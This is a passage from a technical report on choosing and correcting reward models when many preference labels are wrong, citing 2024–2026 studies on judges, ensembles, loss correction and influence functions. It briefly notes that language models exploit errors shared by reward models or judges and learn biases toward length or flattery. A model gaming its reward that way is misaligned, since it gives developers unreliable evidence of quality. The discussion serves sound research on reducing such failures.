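Coverage can also lapse during training, as the language model starts to produce outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that a fixed reward model gradually lost accuracy on validation data, while one updated during training kept its accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for a fixed model that predicted the results of proposed experiments. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) addresses this decline by collecting fresh grades on the current model's outputs at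 fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps.

### From easy questions to hard ones

If developers can't get labels on hard questions, they have to train the reward model on easy ones and rely on its judgement carrying over. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence that it can, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5. Using these models to help choose among many attempted solutions worked better than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems.

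Using such a reward model to train a language model gave less clear results. Accuracy on the whole test rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all levels. But accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems. With another training method, accuracy on the hard problems fell to 10.7% when the reward model scored hard problems too.

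In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems selected from 16 programs. Compared with a single standard attempt, this raised average accuracy from 19.4% to 25.8% on interview-level problems, but only from 8.5% to 10.0% on competition problems. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which a reward model trained only on MATH did better than another of similar size on two harder sets.

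The evidence against easy-to-hard transfer comes mostly from larger steps in difficulty. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores out of 100 for finding the first mistake in a solution. A reward model trained on human labels for MATH solutions scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 44.3 on Omni-MATH, a much harder set. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which required proofs. A leading open reward model scored 37.3 on this benchmark, down from 78.3 on an older one.

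Weaker models failed there by marking nearly every step as correct. A reward model with that fault would reward any confident proof. Stronger models' scores fell less, and GPT-5, the best of the 29 systems tested, scored 69.7. The models were from 2025, so the gap is probably smaller now, but a developer can't assume that a given reward model has closed it.

Language models can also reject correct answers when checking them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that this was the main effect of making problems harder. In 39.1% of such rejections on hard problems, the model had worked out its own reference answer and got it wrong. The overall score can hide both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, so the developer should count them separately on a small set of hard problems. Labeling even a small set can take a long time. The labels for the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took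 more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours each.

Experiments on solving problems, as opposed to judging solutions, are divided too:

- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that almost every training method it tried on easy tasks also improved results on harder ones.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains one level up that flattened as problems became more complex.
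- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions into ten bins by difficulty. Models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but got much worse from the middle of the range upwards.
- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also found that models trained on easier problems failed to generalise upwards.

The size of the gap in difficulty may explain much of this disagreement, but the type of task also matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are easier than others to check relative to how hard they are to solve. A developer can reasonably expect transfer over one or two levels of difficulty, particularly on such tasks, but should pay for expert labels before relying on it over a larger gap.

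### Written principles

People or models can apply written principles instead of judging each output freely. This works well when the principles are specific. In *MKA* (2026), a set of professional tasks, the criteria were factual checks, such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. Chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.996 among human experts and 0.911 between the experts and an automated rater. Writing the criteria takes most of the effort, and the resulting judgments are probably biased towards qualities that are easy to specify.

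Broad principles leave much more room for disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) asked three leading models whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. One model flagged 48.1% and another 35.5%. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.42, and most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not oversights.

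*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that gaps and contradictions in such rules leave annotators and training algorithms wide discretion, and that trained models resolve the conflicts differently. Principles therefore predict behaviour least well where the developer most needs guidance. If careful judges repeatedly disagree about the same clause, more labels won't help until somebody decides what the clause means and rewrites it.

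### Judgements by other models

A language model can judge thousands of pairs for the price of a few expert comparisons, but a high average accuracy can hide weaker performance on some kinds of data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, the judges were right on 92% of pairs from a general benchmark but only 71% of pairs from a safety dataset.

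Asking several models adds less evidence than their number suggests, because they often make errors on the same items. On the general benchmark, the correlation between these judges' errors was 0.56, and when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Ten judgements from weaker models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two kinds of automated judge from different vendors.

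The greatest danger is that the judge shares its errors with the corrupted data. Suppose one candidate is perfect, and a rival that has learned the corrupted annotators' preference for long answers disagrees with it on 10% of pairs. A model judge with the same preference could be right on 92% of all pairs but wrong on 80% of the disputed ones, if all its errors fall there. It would then pick the rival almost every time, and more labels from it would make that mistake more likely.

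Trusted labels, including human ones, can reverse the choice between two candidates once the labels' error rate exceeds half the rate at which the candidates disagree. If two candidates differ on 10% of pairs, a trusted set with 6% wrong labels is safe only if the errors don't cluster on the disputed pairs. Adding more labels doesn't fix such clustering. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a reward model trained on a large set of automatically estimated labels was much worse at locating mistakes than one trained on a smaller set of human labels.

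*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Choosing a checker that is more accurate on a fixed test doesn't guarantee better results after training. Egashira and colleagues cite a finding that language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed mathematical data but were easier to exploit and led to worse results after training.

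The simplest safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the disputed pairs. If the judge agrees with them much less often on this sample than on other pairs, the developer shouldn't use it to choose. If the judge's errors can be measured, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a way to include its rates of false acceptance and correct acceptance in the final estimate, separately for different kinds of output if necessary.

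Hossain and colleagues also use a small trusted set to measure errors that judges share. When they randomly flipped 10% of the trusted labels, their estimate rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, so occasional careless mistakes in that set do little harm. Mixing strong and weak judges doubled the independent evidence on the general benchmark, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

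### Public benchmarks and overused test sets

Public benchmarks for reward models are free to use and usually carefully labeled, but someone else chose the prompts and the standard of correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,865 prompts in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with results on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

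The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good systems. High-scoring reward models often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the one being trained. A developer can use the benchmark to reject weak candidates, but has to run trial training to choose among the good ones.

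Other benchmarks are less predictive of how well the trained system performs. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy in picking the better answer was only weakly related to the trained system's quality, while a score that also checked the reward model's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with it on one dataset. For individual taste, which is even harder to predict, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between its own scores and the performance of the resulting systems, and 0.14 or less for two earlier benchmarks.

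Any test set, public or private, also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because luck inflates the highest score. If 100 versions of a reward model each have a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors, the best will score about 78% on the same 200 trusted comparisons.

The sample sizes for choosing from a list assume that the list was fixed before anyone looked at the trusted labels. With a tolerance of 5 points, choosing among 100 fixed candidates takes about 6,600 comparisons. But if the developer adjusts each version in response to the last result, 100 rounds of "better" or "worse" could lead to any of 2^100 versions, and choosing among that many takes about 58,000 comparisons, as shown earlier. This is a worst case, but it explains why a trusted set large enough for one choice may be far too small for a hundred rounds of tuning.

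Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of overuse in the original RewardBench. Scores on it matched scores on their new benchmark less closely for outside developers' models than for the team's own models, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Leading models also scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but that is weaker evidence because the team deliberately made it harder.

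The clearest sign of overfitting to the trusted set is a score that keeps rising on that set while accuracy on fresh comparisons stays flat. Testing the selected model on held-back comparisons can guard against this, but only if the developer uses them once, for the final decision, and replaces them before the next project.

### Whose preferences count as honest

In the theory, even careful and sincere annotators count as corrupted if they are outside the group the developer wants to study, like the non-students in Meister and Valiant's example. Whoever picks the trusted judges therefore decides whose preferences count, and a different panel could produce a different reward model from the same data.

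A mixed panel doesn't avoid this decision. Suppose 60% of the trusted judges come from one group and 40% from another, and the two groups hold opposite views on every disputed pair. The candidate that matches the first group's views agrees with 60% of the labels and wins with 95% confidence after about 150 of them. More labels increase that confidence, and the second group's views don't change which candidate wins.

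Before treating disagreement as error, the developer can ask the judges to explain their choices to one another. A judge who overlooked a wrong date will usually change their answer on seeing it. If the judges accept the same facts but still disagree, and give the same answers when asked again later, the disagreement probably comes from different values, which more careful annotation will not change.

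A list can include a good candidate for each sufficiently large group, so the developer can run the selection separately with trusted judges from each group and keep several winners. How to combine the winners, or which to use for whom, is then a decision about authority that data cannot settle.

At present the companies that train the models mostly make that decision, and not all in the same way. Han and colleagues argue that a chatbot should serve its actual users, not annotators who follow a researcher's guidelines. OpenAI concluded from its failed update that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. A developer who takes either view can at least name the chosen group before selection starts and publish how often the resulting reward model agrees with the groups left out.

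## Applying the idea to neural reward models

The guarantees for lists apply to linear reward functions with fixed features, and no theorem guarantees that a list of neural reward models contains a good one. The guarantees rely on assumptions about how honest data is distributed. Raghavendra and Yau, for example, assume that honest points follow a normal distribution when they estimate averages. A neural reward model learns its features during training, and nobody knows what distribution honest data follows in them. The counting arguments that limit the length of a list also work only if candidates can't fit much data by chance. A large network can fit almost any quarter of a dataset, so the number of plausible candidates has no useful limit.

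Developers can still produce several candidate reward models and use trusted comparisons to choose or combine them. They have to test the result, though, because it comes with no guarantee.

### How neural reward models respond to wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments on HH-RLHF that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, from 0% to 50%. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of pairs swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average gap between its rewards for the two answers had already halved with 16% of pairs swapped. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 33%.

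With half the pairs swapped, the labels carry no information, but the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 on clean data. A network that learns nothing from its labels can therefore still have a systematic bias in its scores, and other networks of the same kind may well share it.

These tests stop at 50% swaps. Beyond that point, random swaps reverse the learned ordering, so an accuracy of 61% at 30% swaps would become about 39% at 70%. The preference for length would disturb this symmetry somewhat.

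Random labels do less damage than swapped ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.757 on RewardBench when half its training labels were random and 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. With half the labels random, roughly three quarters are still correct, because a random label is right about half the time.

### Ordinary ensembles

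The easiest way to get several candidates is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But language models could still exploit errors that all members shared.

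A corrupted majority produces this kind of shared error. In the worked pair, if the dishonest three quarters of annotators all pick b, only 20% of labels favour a. A random sample of 500 labels will almost always contain between 15% and 25% for a, so every member of the ensemble learns to score b above a. Changing the seed changes where training starts, but most of the labels still favour b.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble's members doesn't help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging can remove independent errors but not shared ones, and notes that members often come from the same base model. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the errors that cancel in the average are the ones that make members disagree. Close agreement among members is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right.

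Sampling whole annotators gives more useful variety than sampling comparisons. At α = 0.25, a developer who trains 11 models, each on one randomly chosen annotator's labels, has a 96% chance of including at least one honest annotator. Larger random groups work less well. If three of five annotators are honest and the other two always pick b, answer a gets only 49% of the labels in the worked pair, so at least four must be honest for a to win a majority. Only 1.6% of random groups meet this condition, so the developer would need about 190 models for a 95% chance of including one. However, few annotators provide enough comparisons to train a large network on their labels alone.

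### Heads trained to disagree

An alternative is to train one network with several output layers, or heads, and push the heads towards different explanations of the data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method of this kind called DivDis. It minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ),

where L is head i's error on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data, summed over pairs of heads. It is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. R discourages a head from giving nearly every item the same label, and the two λ values set the strength of the penalties. A training step costs about twice as much as usual. The developer then collects trusted labels for the items on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

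In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land, so a classifier could use either the bird or the background. The test photographs included all the combinations. On the hardest combination, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was right 34.8% of the time, while DivDis, with two heads and 16 trusted labels, reached 82.4%. Applying the same selection step to an ordinary ensemble gave 36.0%, so the trusted labels were useful only because DivDis had produced a good candidate to select.

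DivDis did less well on a dataset of faces in which the misleading feature was only partly reliable. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method whose settings were tuned using group labels.

Lee and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, not reward models, and didn't add wrong labels. Their method also requires every head to fit the labelled data. This suits a dataset in which the better answer is always the longer one, since one head can learn quality and another can learn length. But if three quarters of the labels are hostile, a head with the honest preferences fits the data badly, and training pushes it towards the majority's preferences.

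DivDis also avoids pairs of heads that are exact opposites, because such heads rely on the same features. When comparisons are corrupted, the opposite of a learned ranking may be the correct one. A developer can add it to the list without more training by reversing the sign of the reward.

### One reward function for each group

Mixture models don't require every candidate to fit all the data. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each label comes from one of K hidden groups, each with its own reward function rₖ. For a prompt x, the probability that the label favours a is

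P(a preferred to b) = Σₖ πₖ(x) σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b)),

where πₖ(x) is group k's share of the labels for that prompt. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot control, with several reward models whose weights depend on the behaviour being judged.

Neither formula solves the problem of anonymous comparisons. If 25% of annotators have the honest preferences in the worked pair and 75% always pick b, the labels have the same distribution as those from a single group with a reward gap of −1.36. The mixture fits no better than one reward model, so the training objective does not favor separating the groups. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that *PrefMoE*'s components don't correspond to identifiable annotators.

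When the dataset records annotators, the developer can assign each annotator, rather than each label, to a group. Training then alternates between estimating every annotator's group and refitting each group's reward function. If the groups differ clearly, the first step needs relatively few answers from each annotator. Suppose two groups hold opposite preferences on pairs like the one in the worked example. Each answer changes the odds between the groups by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. If eight of an annotator's ten answers favour one group, the odds shift towards that group by a factor of about 8,000.

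At α = 0.25, the annotators can split into four groups as large as the honest one, so K should be at least 4, with a few extra components for guessers and smaller groups. With too few components, the honest annotators may share a reward function with others. Training can also converge to a poor grouping, so it helps to repeat it from several starting points and add the distinct results to the list.

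### List algorithms on frozen features

A developer can match the theory more closely by freezing a language model and treating its last internal representation as a fixed set of features. The developer can then run a list algorithm on the annotators' average feature differences, as described earlier.

An 8-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 such features, so the requirement of d/α annotators is 16,000, which few datasets can meet. Keeping only the 100 directions in which the features vary most reduces the requirement to 400. The method for comparisons also requires rescaling these directions to have equal variance. A base language model is a safer source of features than an existing reward model, which may have learned the same biases as the annotators.

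*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) compares algorithms of this type experimentally, by their error at a fixed list length and their list length at a fixed error. Its algorithm is for data with several real groups, some smaller than the set of outliers. According to the paper, ordinary robust clustering methods such as DBSCAN can also produce a list, but don't come with a way to choose their settings. For a first attempt, a developer could run DBSCAN with several settings and keep all the large clusters.

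The features may leave out something the honest annotators care about. To check, the developer can use the same features to fit a linear reward function to trusted comparisons or a cleaner public dataset. If this function does much worse than a fully trained reward model, a list based on those features is unlikely to contain a good candidate.

### Reweighting heads with a few labels

With candidates in hand, the developer can combine them instead of picking a single winner. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which made it only 0.03% larger. A fixed random network added to each head's output kept the heads different from one another. Their method, HyRe, then gives head k a weight proportional to

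e^(−mₖ),

where mₖ is the number of trusted comparisons the head gets wrong. Each extra mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, and no further training is necessary.

The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench. Trusted pairs are counted per kind of question in the benchmark. The last row shows accuracy with the best possible weights, found using the test answers.

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
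|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 trusted pair | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 trusted pairs | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 trusted pairs | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best possible weights | 93.1 | 97.2 |

The gains are small but require few resources, and the last row suggests that more labels could increase them. Counting mistakes also worked better than using the usual loss, under which one mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head. With ten trusted pairs, accuracy on one set of questions was 71.3% when counting mistakes and 62.3% when using the usual loss.

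Reweighting can only bring out preferences that some heads already represent. On HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons, HyRe raised accuracy from 52.2% for the original reward model to 57.7%, while fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. HyRe also did no better than equal weights on four datasets in which the inputs, not people's preferences, had changed.

Lee and colleagues didn't test corrupted training labels. If 99 heads have learned the majority's preferences and one has learned the honest preferences, that one gets most of the weight once it has made five fewer mistakes than each of the others. If it is right on 75% of disputed pairs and the others on 25%, that takes about ten trusted comparisons. But if all 100 heads favour long answers, every weighted average of them will too.

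Five trusted pairs are also too few to choose reliably between two heads. If the heads' errors are independent, one that is right 60% of the time will score at least as well as one that is right 80% of the time in 36% of such tests.

### Correcting the loss with a small trusted set

Trusted labels can also be used during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used them to estimate how the untrusted labels had gone wrong. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

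1. Train a classifier to predict the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted items. For all items whose true label is i, average the probability it gives to each label j. This estimates how often the corruption turns i into j.
3. Train a new classifier whose predictions, after applying these corruption rates, match the untrusted labels. Train it on the trusted labels too, without the correction.

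They tested the method with 0% to 100% of the untrusted labels flipped, in steps of ten percentage points. The next table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over all the flip rates, for small text classifiers on two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Dataset | Trusted share | Trusted data only | All data, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 5% (about 390 labels) | 45.4 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
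| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 25% | 26.1 | 48.7 | 21.7 |
| IMDB | 5% (1,250 labels) | 36.9 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| IMDB | 25% | 22.2 | 39.4 | 18.5 |

In every row, correcting the untrusted data worked best, and ignoring it worked better than using it uncorrected. On the first dataset, the advantage of correction over using trusted data alone shrank from 20.5 points to 4.4 as the trusted set grew. The averages understate the difficulty at flip rates near 50%, because they also include rates near 100%, where labels are almost as informative as clean ones once the method reverses them.

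Hendrycks and colleagues also labeled images in ten categories using a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time. With 1% of the data trusted, the corrected model had an error rate of 26.9%, compared with 28.3% for an uncorrected one. A 60% error rate is less serious with ten categories than with two, because the right category can still be the most common label.

Preferences depart from the method's assumptions in two ways. First, step 2 is accurate when each item has one definite right answer, but honest judges disagree. If all pairs resemble the worked pair and 75% of untrusted labels are flipped, step 2 estimates a flip rate of about 60%. The corrected model still learns the right ordering, but it overstates the reward gaps. Second, the method uses the same corruption rates for every item. If error rates differ between topics, the developer needs a separate estimate for each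 one.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, extended loss correction to language reward models with flip rates that vary by response. Their data labels single responses as good or bad. For each response, the method predicts the chance μ that a good label was recorded as bad and the chance ν of the reverse. If the recorded label is y, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, the recovered label is

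(y − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

The method adjusts μ and ν until the recovered labels resemble trusted labels on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a loss that corrects for the flipped labels on average.

Trusted labels made up 5% of the training data. On HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained without correction had an R² of −0.187, worse than predicting the average every time. (An R² of 1 would be perfect.) Gold Loss Correction raised it to 0.076 and CleanRM to 0.343. A version of CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses reached 0.100, so estimating a separate rate for each response accounted for nearly half of CleanRM's gain over the uncorrected model. The best method that didn't use trusted labels also improved on the uncorrected model, reaching 0.286.

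Pan and colleagues found similar gains on models of up to 70 billion parameters. When they used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its share of safe replies rose from 66.5% to 79.4% on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests.

CleanRM requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every response, which excludes responses whose labels are wrong more often than right in both directions. Its tests of different noise levels used flip rates from 5% to 20%. If an audit shows that 75% of labels on some topic are reversed, a developer could first reverse every label on that topic, which leaves a flip rate of 25%. Reversing the labels wouldn't help if most of them reflected a different preference rather than the opposite of the correct one.

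### Tracing harmful labels

Another approach is to look for the individual comparisons that make the reward model disagree with trusted judges. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how the loss on trusted comparisons would change if a training comparison had slightly more weight. For training comparison i, the influence is

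−∇L_trustedᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The two gradients measure how the trusted loss and the loss on comparison i change with the network's weights. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that comparison i is probably harmful.

A direct calculation requires too much computation for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated H and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

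They tested the method on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, with 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they flipped 6.6% of labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour flattering ones. A flipped comparison had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. For length, 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect flipped labels accurately.

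The method also found errors in the original dataset. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons it flagged as most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. But they judged 38 of the flagged comparisons correct and the other 15 ties, so automatically reversing all 100 would corrupt almost as many labels as it fixed.

The trusted comparisons have to match the problem, so a developer needs some idea of which bias to look for. The length test used trusted pairs in which the better answer was also concise. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

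These experiments involved few wrong labels, and influence scores describe only small changes to a trained model. When most labels are corrupted, removing the worst few per cent won't recover the honest preferences. Averaging each annotator's scores may be more useful. If scores are roughly normal and independent, and each annotator's comparisons are either all biased or all sound, averaging ten scores per annotator would raise the 80% figure above 99%.

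### Which experiments went past 50%

Most tests on neural networks corrupt less than half of the preference labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, tests robust reward-model training with up to 40% of labels flipped.

| Source | Models | Trusted labels | Corruption tested | Past 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (DivDis) | Image and text classifiers | 16 by default | None added | No |
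| Lee and colleagues (HyRe) | Reward models, 2 and 8 billion parameters | 1 to 10 per kind of question | None added | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Small text and image classifiers | 5% to 25% in the flip tests | 0% to 100% | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 5% of the data | 5% to 20% in the noise tests | No |
| Min and colleagues | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 50 to 2,629 | 4% to 7% | No |
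| *Aligning to Illusions* | DeBERTa and a 2-billion-parameter model | None | 0% to 50% swapped | No |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | None | Half or all labels random | Only with all labels random |

In their tests, Hendrycks and colleagues flipped labels at fixed rates, which a team can estimate from a small trusted set. A majority with its own consistent preferences is harder to handle. A team can simulate this case by taking a fairly clean dataset with annotator identities and replacing every choice made by three quarters of the annotators with whichever answer is longer. If the team's method can't recover the original preferences in this test, the team shouldn't rely on it for real data.

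### A procedure for a team

Suppose a team has a dataset that records annotators and can afford 1,500 trusted comparisons. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 740 trusted comparisons for training and for estimating flip rates. Collect another 200 at random from the prompts the reward model will face, and set them aside for the final test. Keep the remaining 560 judgements for choosing between candidates.
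2. Train one reward model on the trusted comparisons alone and another on all the untrusted data. The first is the baseline that every other method has to beat.
3. Produce about eight candidates. Include both models from step 2, the reverse of the untrusted model, a loss-corrected model, and reward functions for groups of annotators found by a mixture model or by clustering on frozen features.
4. Run the candidates on unlabelled pairs and drop near-duplicates. If almost all of them agree, go back to step 3 and use smaller groups of annotators.
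5. Hold a knockout tournament on disputed pairs. With judges who are right 82% of the time, each match takes about 80 comparisons, or 560 for all seven matches.
6. Find the annotators who agree with the winner clearly more often than chance, and train a full reward model on their labels and the 740 trusted comparisons.
7. Compare this model with the trusted-only baseline on the 200 reserved comparisons. If the two disagree on 60 of them, the new model should be right on at least 39 before the team prefers it. Otherwise, the team should keep the baseline and spend its remaining budget on more trusted labels.
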